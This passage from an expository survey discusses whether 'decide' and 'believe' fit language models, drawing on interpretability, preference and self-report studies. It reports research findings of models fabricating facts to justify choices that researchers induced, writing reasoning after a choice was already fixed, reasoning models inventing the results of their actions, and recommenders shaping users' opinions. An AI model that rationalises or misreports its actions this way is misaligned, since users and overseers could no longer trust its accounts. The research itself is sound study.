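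Kenton and colleagues analysed a recommender that chose posts to maximize the clicks predicted by a model of the user. An earlier analysis had concluded that such a system had no incentive to change anyone's opinions. Kenton and colleagues replied that this depends on where the model comes from. If developers train it on past clicks, a change in how posts affect people's opinions will change the predicted clicks, and therefore which posts the system chooses. For example, if angry posts began to bore people instead of making them angrier, the system would show fewer of them after retraining. On this reading, the recommender and its training influence opinions in a goal-directed way, even though the system's objective doesn't include opinions.

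The recommender's maximum score on the third test is high because it chooses among many posts, which doesn't make it cleverer than a chess engine. MacDermott and colleagues describe the score as a measure of evidence. It also depends on which goal someone tests. X's feed would probably score well on getting reactions and worse on giving people what they enjoy. If investigators suspect a recommender of influencing its users but don't know how, they can search a whole class of goals for the one that fits best. But they would need to try other ways of ranking posts, because records of the existing feed are not enough.

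### Which goal, exactly?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, concluded that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their counterexamples are weak. For example, they argued that in a maze without cheese, every behaviour is equally directed towards cheese. But MEG is zero for every behaviour in that maze, which seems right.

They made a better point about detail when they asked how to tell the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it in under a certain number of minutes. Behaviour can sometimes settle this in chess, since a network that makes aimless moves in a won position evidently isn't trying to win quickly. But there is always a more specific goal that fits the same games. They also pointed out that MEG assumes a single agent in an environment that doesn't respond strategically. A chess engine faces an opponent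 who does, and calculating what each should expect of the other quickly becomes impractical.

The scores measure how well a chosen model fits a system, so they depend on the model as well as the system. Two investigators who agree on the model, the goal and the data should still get the same score.

### Measuring language models

MacDermott and colleagues warned against scoring a language model on the text it produces. If the class of possible goals is broad enough, any system that always responds in the same way perfectly pursues the goal of producing its own outputs. Researchers therefore give models tasks with checkable results.

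Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate how hard a model tries from how able it is. Their measure is:

GD = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R** − *R*₀)

*R* is the model's average result, *R*₀ is the result of acting at random, and *R** is the result expected if the model used its abilities fully, estimated by testing it on each part of the task separately. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using measurements that were slightly wrong each time. If random towers average 15 cm, and a model capable of 17 cm builds one of 16 cm, it scores 0.5.

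Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, and most scored below 1. All of them measured the blocks fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking more. Everitt and colleagues noted that developers may have trained the models to finish quickly, which is a competing goal, so the results may not show a general lack of effort. The models are also old now, and the experiment left out reasoning models because they often made up the results of their actions.

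Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) argued in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that behaviour alone is not enough to judge whether a system is goal-directed. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate grid mazes. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference to its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key. But when there was a key and no door, it still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key.

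An observer could explain this as a second goal or as a distraction. Arghal and colleagues looked for more evidence inside the network, where they could read a rough map of the maze and some of the model's upcoming moves. The model's actions broadly fitted that map. Reading information out of a network doesn't by itself show that the network used it, which is why Jenner and colleagues had also interfered with the chess network's activity.

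A language model might pass the adaptation test, unlike other networks whose weights are fixed once training ends. If someone tells it that two buttons have been swapped and it then presses the other one, it has adapted without retraining, much as a person would.

### Deliberation and experience

All three tests concern goal-directedness, but some definitions of agency require more. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) reserves the term for systems that deliberate using a model of the world, and counts thermostats as agents only in a broad, metaphorical sense. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a thermostat doesn't qualify either, because it compares the temperature with a setting but doesn't appraise whether the difference matters.

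A system can do well on the three tests without deliberating. Imagine a table listing the move that a strong chess engine would make in every position. No computer could store it, but a machine that looked up its moves there would behave exactly as the engine does and get the same results on the first and third tests, without ever comparing two moves. The adaptation test would distinguish the table from a program that searches, but a system that adjusts its rule by blind trial and error would pass that test without having to weigh any reasons.

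Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is an even worse measure of consciousness. A person who is awake but completely paralysed can't affect anything, so their MEG is zero for every goal, yet they may be in severe pain.

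## What in a language model could be a decision or an evaluation

The part of a thermostat that turns the heater on is easy to identify, but it is harder to say what "it decided" refers to in a language model. The phrase could mean that the model picked a word, arrived at an answer before it began to write, reasoned to a conclusion, or sent a command to another program. These events happen in different ways, and "decided" may fit some better than others.

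### How a language model picks a word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network takes in all the text so far and gives a score to every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(*i*) = e^(*sᵢ*/*T*) / Σ*ⱼ* e^(*sⱼ*/*T*)

Here *sᵢ* is the score of token *i*, and *T* is a setting called the temperature. The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again to get the next one.

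Suppose there are only three candidates, with scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1:

| Candidate | Score | e^score | Probability at *T* = 1 | Probability at *T* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 7.39 | 66% | 86% |
| B | 1.0 | 2.72 | 24% | 12% |
| C | 0.1 | 1.11 | 10% | 2% |

At a temperature of 1, the exponentials add up to about 11.2, and the highest-scoring token's 7.39 is 66 percent of that. Halving the temperature doubles every score before the program takes the exponentials, and this increases that token's share. At temperatures close to zero, the program almost always picks the token with the highest score.

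To make the draw, the program generates a random number between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, any number below 0.66 gives A, a number from 0.66 to 0.90 gives B, and anything higher gives C. If the number is 0.75, the model writes B. At a temperature of 0.5, the same number would have given A.

### Whether the draw is a decision

The draw is a decision in the selection sense, since several outputs were possible and their chances depended on the input. The input explains why B had a 24 percent chance, but B came up this time because of the random number. There is no further reason why the model decided on B instead of A.

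Most of a language model's word selections settle nothing anyone cares about, such as whether a sentence uses "big" or "large". These are too trivial to call decisions, even when setting the temperature to zero has removed chance from them.

A few of the random draws that select a model's words strongly affect the rest of its response. Suppose you ask a model whether to accept a job, and ask for the answer first. The model gives "Yes" a 55 percent chance and "No" 45 percent. The word that is drawn becomes part of the network's input, and the model may go on to write a confident paragraph in its favour. The reasons in that paragraph did not produce the answer, and a different draw might have led to an equally confident paragraph for the opposite view.

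### A rhyme chosen in advance

A better candidate for a decision is a choice that the network makes internally before it appears in the text. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found internal activity that stood for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that the model did not wait until the last word to look for a rhyme.

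They also suppressed this activity and added activity for "green" instead, and the model then tended to write a different line that led up to "green". Jacopin (2026) recounts in *Planning or Improvisation?* that in a sample of 25 poems, adding a planned word made the line end with that word 70 percent of the time. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

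This fits McCarthy's definition of a deliberate action fairly well, because when the researchers changed only the planned word, the model wrote a different line. The model also represented two alternatives, as a chess program does, but nobody has shown that it compared their consequences.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) proposed in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a model plans only if something inside it represents a later word and causes the model to write both that word and earlier text that the word fits. Their simplest example is "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model about to write "accountant" has to write "an" first. In the 14-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen-3, they found activity representing "accountant" before the model wrote the article. Removing such activity made the model worse at producing "an". On rhyming couplets, though, the Qwen-3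 models often identified a rhyme early but seldom planned far ahead.

Researchers often look for plans with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something about the output from the network's internal activity. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that in the largest models of three families, a probe could often predict the coming rhyme from activity at the line break. They then replaced that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this shifted the new line to the other rhyme up to 63 percent of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect, because those models kept relying on the last word of the first line and did not use the rhyme information present at the line break.

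Jacopin tried to repeat Anthropic's result on four small open models and could not find a plan at the line break. In the most thorough test, replacing the whole internal state there changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. Jacopin doesn't consider this a refutation, because the models were far smaller than Claude and the tools for examining them were cruder.

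### Choices that precede the reasoning

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such models reason first and decide afterwards, or the other way round. The researchers gave two open models requests along with lists of tools (programs a model can call), and recorded whether the model used one. They then tried to predict tool use with a probe, using only the model's activity before the first word of reasoning. Given one case in which the model went on to use a tool and one in which it didn't, the probe would give the first a higher score more than nine times in ten.

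Predicting the choice from internal activity may show less than it seems to, because an outsider could also predict that a model won't use a tool when someone asks for a song and no tool plays music. So Esakkiraja and colleagues changed the internal activity to push the models towards or away from using a tool. At the strongest settings, this reversed between 11 and 79 percent of the choices, depending on the model, the test and the direction of the push. A push derived from an unrelated task reversed none.

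One user asked for "Baby Shark" when the only tool available set the volume. Without interference, the model replied that it couldn't play songs. When the researchers induced it to use the tool, it wrote that the request was about music, not volume, but then justified using the tool anyway and set the volume to 100. Models often made up facts or dismissed an obstacle to justify a choice that the researchers had induced.

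These results show that the activity influences the choice, but not that the choice was fixed before the reasoning began, because the researchers kept altering the activity while the model was reasoning.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, used the more direct method of stopping a model after each sentence of its reasoning and making it answer at once. With Qwen3-4B, the answer changed at some point in only 32 percent of questions, and after the last change the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. When the task was to pick a tool, the answer almost never changed.

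How far a model's internal activity is ahead of its written reasoning depends a lot on the difficulty of the question. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe of the internal activity with a second language model that read the reasoning as it was written. On questions that mostly required recall, the probe predicted the answer long before the second model could. On hard science questions, DeepSeek-R1's internal activity and written reasoning approached the answer at about the same pace. Passages where a model backtracked or had a sudden realization appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probe also showed a large shift.

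A choice can also take shape during the reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) examines a model that has to choose whether to intervene, and scores predictions of that choice on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the model answered without reasoning, a probe scored 0.997 from the start, while a prediction from the text of the request alone scored 0.621. When the model reasoned first, the probe did little better than the text-based prediction for most of the reasoning, then rose to 0.976 at the end.

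A model's reasoning may have mattered even when its final answer matches its first one. When a doctor suspects appendicitis at a glance and a scan confirms it, the scan still mattered if a different result would have changed the diagnosis. To test whether a model's reasoning matters in this way, researchers have to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes with it. They can't tell from how long or thoughtful the reasoning seems, or from the match between the first and final answers.

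### Conclusions in writing, and the chess explanations

Written reasoning can affect a language model's answer because the model reads its own text. When it does, it is the closest thing in the model to deliberation that outsiders can read. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 by writing that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and adding them to get 408. If someone changed the 340 to 350 before the model went on, a model relying on its written steps would answer 418. For such a model, the text is part of how it reaches its conclusion, so "it worked out that the answer was 408" is a fair description.

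An explanation may have no such role, particularly when the model has already chosen. Chess is a good test because the possible moves are known and an engine can evaluate them. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (Parfenova, September 2026) collected moves and explanations for 200 endgame puzzles from several models, mainly GPT-4.1-mini. Parfenova then deleted every mention of the move from an explanation and asked a model to guess the move from the board and the remaining text. If the explanation gave the real grounds for the move, the remaining text should help the model guess it.

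It helped very little. These are the shares of moves that two other models guessed correctly on a set of 50 puzzles:

| Model guessing | Board only | Board and masked explanation | Board and full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.7% | 7.3% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.7% | 2.0% | 73.7% |

The small gains in the middle column could be due to chance. The full explanations helped mostly because they named the move. GPT-4.1-mini did much better at guessing its own moves from masked explanations, getting nearly 40 percent right. But it may have done so partly by choosing the same move again from the board.

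The explanations still influenced how a model ranked moves. When Parfenova gave Qwen2.5-32B a short explanation from a different puzzle, it ranked the correct move among its top three in 26 percent of cases, compared with 42 percent when given only the board.

The guessing models in this study were weak players that often failed to produce a usable move, so they might have missed a clue that a strong player would catch. Removing the names of squares can also remove a legitimate reason for a move, since a fork is hard to describe without saying where the pieces are. Parfenova calls the test a behavioural proxy and doesn't claim to have seen how the models chose. GPT-4.1-mini is also a poor guide to current models. It found the puzzle's solution only 8 percent of the time, and about half of its moves were legal.

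The comparison with an engine doesn't depend on how well the language model plays. A program that searches picks its move by the score, so the +1.5 it displays is a number it used. If a language model writes its move and then adds that White is "clearly better", that sentence came too late to affect the move. A sentence written before the move may affect it, but somebody still has to show that it did.

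Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, connected a chess network to a small language model. They estimate the program's rating at 2697, compared with 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The program analyses the positions after its leading candidate moves and merges the results into one explanation, which the researchers then train it to write directly. The explanations therefore come from a real comparison of moves, but the trained program doesn't repeat that comparison when it writes them. The researchers assess playing strength, puzzle solving and coherence, which don't show whether an explanation reflects how the program chose its move. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026), a survey of 84 groups of chess studies, treats an explanation's correctness and its faithfulness to the reasoning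 as separate things to measure.

### Actions taken with tools

A language model can use tools to act outside the conversation, for example to set the volume to 100. The developer lists the available tools in the model's input, the model writes a command in a fixed format, and other software carries it out. "The model decided to set the volume to 100" is then true in the same way as "the thermostat decided to turn on the heat", and a log records exactly when it happened.

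The model's alternatives are more varied than the thermostat's. In one test that Esakkiraja and colleagues used, the correct response may be to use a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information, or say that the available tools can't help, depending on the request. The model can also discuss these options before choosing, though that discussion may be a rationalization.

A command consists of tokens, so chance can affect it too. If a model deletes a file, an investigator could run the same input a hundred times. If the model deletes the file every time, it has a stable disposition to do so in that situation. If it deletes the file in 60 runs and asks for permission in the other 40, "it decided to delete the file" leaves out the role of chance. The engineers who connected a deletion tool without requiring permission also made a decision, and they didn't make it at random. Whether a command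 to issue a refund or cancel a contract binds anyone depends on the authority people have given the system.

### Reward models and graders

Developers often train a separate network, called a reward model, to give answers a number. People compare pairs of answers, and the training adjusts the numbers to predict which one they prefer. A common formula is:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B))

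If answer A scores 1.5 and answer B scores 0.5, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A about 73 percent of the time. Adding 10 to both scores would not change this prediction. Anyone can test the prediction by collecting pairs of answers whose scores are one point apart and asking people which answer they prefer.

The reward model evaluates answers in the sense that it scores them, as a chess engine scores positions. It can predict people's preferences accurately and still give a high score to a flattering falsehood, if that is what people prefer. Developers use its scores to train the assistant, and it is usually not used in the conversations that follow. So if a chatbot writes that it has evaluated its answer and is happy with it, it is generally not reporting the reward model's score.

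Researchers also use language models as graders. Esakkiraja and colleagues used GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to sort the effects of their interference into six categories. They set the temperature to zero and showed each pair of responses in both orders, in case order affected the verdict. The two graders agreed on between 62% and 93% of examples. Two graders picking at random from six categories would agree 1 time in 6, or more often if both favoured a common category. The paper gives this chance as 1 in 36, which is the chance that both would pick one particular category. The observed agreement is still well above 1 in 6, although two graders can share a mistake.

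This kind of grading is harder to classify than a reward model's number. The researchers wrote the standard, as a teacher writes an answer key. But no one could write a simple rule for spotting that a response "invents facts", and the grader has to apply the phrase to cases the researchers never saw. This takes more than counting, though a grader can do it without holding that inventing facts is bad. The grader also had to give its category before writing a one-sentence description of the change, so the description could not have helped it choose the category.

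### Stated preferences

If a model held some things to be good and others bad, we would expect its preferences to hang together. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested this in *Utility Engineering* (2025) by asking models to choose between pairs of outcomes. They gave each outcome *x* an average value μ and a spread σ, and looked for the values that best predicted the choices:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ*x*² + σ*y*²))

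Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference in value into a probability. A single set of values fitted the choices of larger, more capable models better, and these models less often preferred A to B and B to C but C to A. Some of the values were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that lives in some countries were worth more than lives in others.

Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reached a very different conclusion in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). They studied whether models have stable cultural values and found that small changes in how they asked a question could alter the answers substantially. They also revisited the choices about lives in different countries, where Mazeika and colleagues had made the models pick one side. When a model could answer that the lives were equally valuable, the apparent national preferences largely disappeared.

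Both results can be right, because a model's choices may fit one scale very well when every question has the same form and fit a different scale when the form changes. People's choices also shift with the wording. But if someone ranked nations by the worth of their citizens' lives and dropped the ranking as soon as a third option appeared, we would wonder whether they had ever held it. Consistent choices within one format are good evidence of a pattern in the answers. To call that pattern a judgement, we would also want it to hold when the questions are reworded and to affect what the model does.

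In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), Valen Tagliabue and Leonard Dung compared models' stated preferences with their choices in a virtual environment where they could move around and pick topics of conversation. The two were reliably correlated in some models and conditions. But when they reworded a questionnaire about the models' well-being without changing its meaning, the answers were inconsistent.

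### How accurate the self-reports are

A manufacturer could build a thermostat that played the words "I decided" through a speaker whenever the heating came on. The words would be true in the selection sense, but the manufacturer would have written them. Nobody writes a language model's sentences about itself in advance. The model learned to produce them from text in which people describe themselves and from further training as an assistant, so they can sound right whether or not they are true.

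A language model can give a wrong explanation of how it reached a correct answer. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, the method taught in school. Inside the network, the researchers found one pathway that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that computed its last digit.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models can accurately report their internal states. He inserted activity representing a particular concept into a model and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time, and it made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. The success rate is low, but guessing can't explain it, because the concept appeared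 nowhere in the text.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is directly relevant to a model's use of "I decided". He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's own reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. It usually called the word an accident. When he also added activity for "bread" to the model's earlier processing, it was more likely to accept the word as its own, and it sometimes made up a reason for it. The model apparently used its earlier internal activity to judge whether it had intended the word. That is a sensible method, but it gave the wrong result here because Lindsey had altered that activity.

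Later work suggests that the ability is narrow. In *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025), Ely Hahami and colleagues found the same 20 percent success rate in a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. That rate collapsed when they changed the task slightly, for instance by offering a multiple choice of concepts. The same model could classify the strength of an injection correctly up to 70 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

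In July 2026 Anthropic described a small set of internal patterns that carry some of Claude's unwritten reasoning. Once "France" is active among them, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked these patterns, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more complex abilities. These findings make it more plausible that a model can hold an unwritten conclusion and use it. They also suggest that fluent conversation depends very little on these patterns, so a model could presumably write a convincing "I decided" without holding such a conclusion.

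Each report therefore needs its own check. "I chose the search tool because you asked for today's price" might be true, and a researcher could test it by removing the request for today's price and seeing whether the model still searches.

### The four machines side by side

| | Thermostat | Chess engine that searches | Recommender system | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it represent alternatives? | No. It has two outputs but compares only a reading with its limits. | Yes. It sets up possible moves and the replies to them. | Yes. It scores each candidate post, usually without working out what would follow. | Yes. It scores every possible next token, and sometimes represents a later word or discusses options in writing. |
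| Where is the score? | There is none, only a temperature reading. | In the evaluation function, whose results pick the move. | In a weighted sum of predicted reactions, which sorts the posts. | In the token scores, which pick words with the help of chance. Reward models and graders produce other scores, usually outside the conversation. |
| Who set the standard? | The designer and the owner | The rules of chess define winning. Programmers or training games supply the estimates. | The company chose the reactions and weights. Users' past behaviour shaped the predictions. | People who wrote the training text, compared answers and designed the training. A user's instructions can add to it. |
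| What counts as an error? | Misreading the room, or failing to switch at the limits | A move that throws away a win or a draw, or scores that don't match results | A wrong forecast of reactions. A post the user dislikes is an error only if the goal was to please. | It depends on the task: a false statement, an illegal move, the wrong tool. An unlikely word isn't an error in itself. |
| Does it describe itself? | No | It displays its score and expected line of play, but gives no account of itself in words. | No. The company writes any explanation that appears beside a post. | Yes, in fluent sentences that are sometimes accurate and sometimes invented |

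## The dispute over applying the words to language models, 2022 to 2026

In December 2022, about a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Murray Shanahan (2022), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, asked his colleagues in *Talking About Large Language Models* to be more careful about how they described such systems. He called it harmless shorthand to say that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed, or that a phone thinks it is in a car park, because nobody takes such remarks seriously. He thought the same shorthand was risky with language models, because they behave so much like people that it is easy to forget how differently they work.

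In Shanahan's main example, Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and then asks a chatbot called BOT. Both answer Burundi. Shanahan accepted that Alice might casually say both knew the answer, but he denied that BOT really did. The language model inside BOT works out which words are likely to follow other words. He argued that knowing "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing where Burundi is, just as someone can know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" without learning any fact about the world. He thought it made more sense to ask whether BOT as a whole had beliefs, but concluded that BOT had none because it couldn't check its sentences against the world.

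This is the most dated part of the argument. Shanahan held that nothing has beliefs about the world unless it can revise them in light of evidence. He said that talk of belief would be less problematic for a system that made guesses about a picture, checked them, and learned not to repeat the false ones. Today's coding agents run the programs they write, read the error messages and try again, so they come closer to meeting his condition than BOT did. But he also thought that Alice's beliefs depend on her sharing a world with other speakers from infancy, which no coding agent has done.

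Shanahan's emphasis has shifted since. In 2023 he and two colleagues proposed that we think of chatbots as playing roles. In a note of December 2024 he complained that readers had taken the 2022 paper to be reductionist, and said he didn't hold that position. In *Simulacra as conscious exotica* (2024), he asked whether it could ever make sense to speak of agents built from language models as conscious. Berger and Dung, in *Mask or Mind*, a draft paper on role play, read him as now allowing that attributing beliefs and intentions may be the best way to interpret some of these agents. The journal version of his original warning, *Talking about large language models* (2024), still describes the systems as fundamentally unlike us. He can consistently hold both views, since some of the words we use for ourselves might still apply to something very unlike us.

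### Accepting the less demanding words

People often ascribe beliefs to language models. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) treat this habit as evidence about what the words mean. They accept that further findings could overturn this evidence, and they examine two strategies for doing so.

Some critics argue that a language model doesn't understand a problem it has solved if it fails when someone changes a detail. Similarly, a tutor would stop believing that a pupil understood arithmetic if the pupil did well on that tutor's tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a failure is evidence against an ability only if no other explanation is as good. For example, language models have miscounted the r's in "strawberry", but this may be because they receive the word as chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry". That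 would make the mistake more like poor eyesight than an inability to count.

Other critics say that the models just predict the next token or just multiply matrices. This explanation rules out a mental one only if the two compete, and Grzankowski and colleagues think they usually don't. Completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is both a prediction task and a reasoning task. "It multiplied matrices" would also explain anything the model wrote, so it doesn't help predict what the model will write. Grzankowski and colleagues make an exception for reports of experience, because training on a great many human descriptions of feelings plausibly explains by itself why a model produces such descriptions.

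Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that people may ascribe belief, desire and knowledge to a model if they use those words in an undemanding sense. For belief, this means roughly that the model has an internal state that represents something and functions as a belief does. They urge caution about more demanding notions, including rational deliberation and consciousness. If they are right, saying that a model "decided" remains doubtful when the word implies rational deliberation, even if no one is claiming that the model has experiences.

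Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go much further in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They start from everyday observations, for example that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions. Answering requires knowledge, they argue, and knowledge requires belief. By similar steps they conclude that ChatGPT has understanding, desires and intentions, leaving aside only consciousness. They deny that their starting observations are loose talk. But McCarthy's reservation program also answers a customer's question about a flight, and a chess engine suggests moves. If these machines answer and suggest in the same sense as ChatGPT, then answering doesn't require much knowledge. If ChatGPT does so in a richer sense, Cappelen and Dever need to establish that before they infer anything from it.

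### Quasi-beliefs

Part of this dispute is about which states should be called "beliefs". In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers sets that question aside by introducing the term "quasi-belief". A system has a quasi-belief that it is raining if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes it is raining. Dennett gave much the same condition for belief itself, but Chalmers uses it only to define his new term, so people who think real belief requires much more can use the term too.

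The blog post *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) describes Claude as quasi-believing in the importance of animal welfare and quasi-desiring to send appreciative emails to famous computer scientists. With the prefix "quasi-", a writer can make these claims without first settling what a belief is.

Chalmers also asks what has these states. He thinks users talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, not to the abstract model or a piece of hardware. "Claude decided to refuse" would then be about one conversation, and Claude might accept the same request in another.

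DeVita objects in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that the theory behind Chalmers's definition ascribes mental states to too many artificial systems. This is a more serious problem for a theory of belief than for an invented word, since it is harmless to say that a thermostat quasi-believes the room is too cold. But if thermostats and people both have quasi-beliefs, learning that a language model has them doesn't tell us which it resembles more.

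### Representations and actions

To have ordinary beliefs and desires, a system presumably has to represent the world and tend to act on what it represents. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) examine these two requirements separately and reach a different conclusion about each.

They think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world. One of their main examples is a model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. A probe of the model's internal activity identified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of only 1.7 percent. Every game of Othello begins with one of four moves. When the researchers left all the games that began with one of those moves out of the training data, the model played those games as well as the others, so it can't simply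 have memorized them.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation. A thermostat's metal strip meets at least two of them, because its bending carries information about the temperature and affects what the thermostat does. But the strip has no internal structure that mirrors the structure of what it represents, and nobody can use it to reason about a room it has never been in.

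They find the evidence on action inconclusive. Coding agents break a task into parts, write a plan and change it when a test fails, and it is natural to describe this in terms of beliefs and intentions. But a user supplies the goal, and the agent usually begins each session with no memory of earlier ones. The objection that the user supplies the goal is weak, because an employee can intend to finish a task that a manager assigned. They are more concerned that slightly rewording a request can make a model behave very differently, and they call this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires.

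In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), Jiayi Geng and colleagues found that models' stated views on moral and political questions could also shift after a long discussion or after reading texts from the other side. The models' choices of tools tended to shift in the same way. A person who changes their mind in a discussion usually keeps the new opinion afterwards, but a model without memory of earlier conversations starts the next one with its old opinion.

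Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. The first is that each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs, which fits Chalmers's view. The second is that the model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and often say things it doesn't believe. The second reply will be hard to refute unless its defenders can predict which answers will change and how. McCarthy allowed us to suppose that a machine was lying only if the rest of its behaviour fitted the supposed goal.

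### Whether bad reasoning counts as thinking

In 2024 the philosophers Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argued that language models do not think at all. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, set out the argument like this:

1. If language models think, they are rational.
2. If language models think, they are not rational.
3. So language models do not think.

In this argument, a thinker is rational if most of its inferences are correct, meaning that the premises entail or support the conclusion. The second premise relies on an idea like the one in Shanahan's Burundi example. Any beliefs a language model reasoned from would be about which words tend to follow which. The model would keep drawing conclusions about countries from premises about words, which Stoljar and Zhang consider a fallacy.

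The Othello model casts doubt on the second premise, because its internal states tracked the board even though it was trained only on moves. Facts about words can also support conclusions about the world. For example, if most writers put Burundi south of Rwanda, then Burundi is probably south of Rwanda.

Gottlieb and colleagues instead reject the first premise, arguing that an incorrect inference is still an inference. A teacher who finds a mistake in a pupil's reasoning doesn't conclude that the pupil wasn't reasoning. So a model whose inferences were all incorrect would be irrational, but it would still be thinking.

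They are right about any inference that actually takes place. Stoljar and Zhang, however, had imagined something that never responds correctly to its evidence, and they thought it better to suppose that it isn't thinking than that it thinks so badly. McCarthy's standards for belief support them, since we gain little by ascribing beliefs that never change reasonably. But the same standards make their second premise less plausible. If we can interpret a model either as having beliefs about word frequencies, which make all its inferences mistaken, or as having beliefs about Burundi, which make many of them sensible, we should choose the beliefs about Burundi.

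Gottlieb and colleagues suspect that if language models think at all, they think only by association, as someone who hears "salt" may think of pepper. In their view, association differs from inference because a good argument can make a person withdraw an inference but won't stop "salt" from bringing pepper to mind. Language models seem to respond to evidence when, for example, they are told that two buttons have been swapped and press the other one. Defenders of the associative view can answer that the sentence about the swap is just another cue with its own associations. If so, a model might think without ever deciding anything in the deliberation sense, because it would never weigh reasons.

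### Role play and make-believe

When researchers asked a GPT model to talk about something that made it anxious, it described a racing heart and sweating palms at the thought of speaking in public, though it has neither a heart nor palms. Berger and Dung use this example to introduce the view that language models play characters. We can say that Hamlet believed he was stabbing Claudius without saying that the actor playing him believed it. In the version Shanahan and his colleagues proposed in 2023, if someone instructs a chatbot to sell cars for more than they are worth, we can say that the salesman it plays is lying without saying that the model intends to deceive.

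Marks and colleagues hold that the network contains representations of many characters, and that later training selects a helpful assistant from among them. Some researchers think that models play roles in certain situations and act on their own intentions in others. Berger and Dung complain that these views are often too vague to test. A very good performance of a deceiver also looks just like deception. Chalmers answers that a model that never drops a character has that character's quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, rather than merely playing it.

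Fintan Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023) instead attributes the pretence to users. Mallory argues that a chatbot's sentences are literally meaningless, because nobody produced them to communicate, but that people treat them as meaningful in a useful game of make-believe. The philosopher Kendall Walton had described such games. If someone tells you that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, they use a fiction about a boot to tell you where a real town is. Similarly, a customer who is told "the chatbot decided that your claim is invalid" could learn something true about what will happen to the claim.

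This approach works well for the electric blanket that "thinks" the room is cold, but with language models it leaves open a question about role play that Shevlin (2026) raises in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*. Characters in novels behave like people because authors with minds make them up. If no mind is behind an AI assistant, it is harder to explain why we can predict the assistant so well by treating it as helpful and honest. Training on human writing is part of the explanation. Shevlin compares early models to a surrealist game in which each player adds to a drawing after seeing only a fragment of it, producing a picture nobody planned. He thinks this comparison no longer fits assistants that keep the same personality while they search the web, take in new information and work with other agents.

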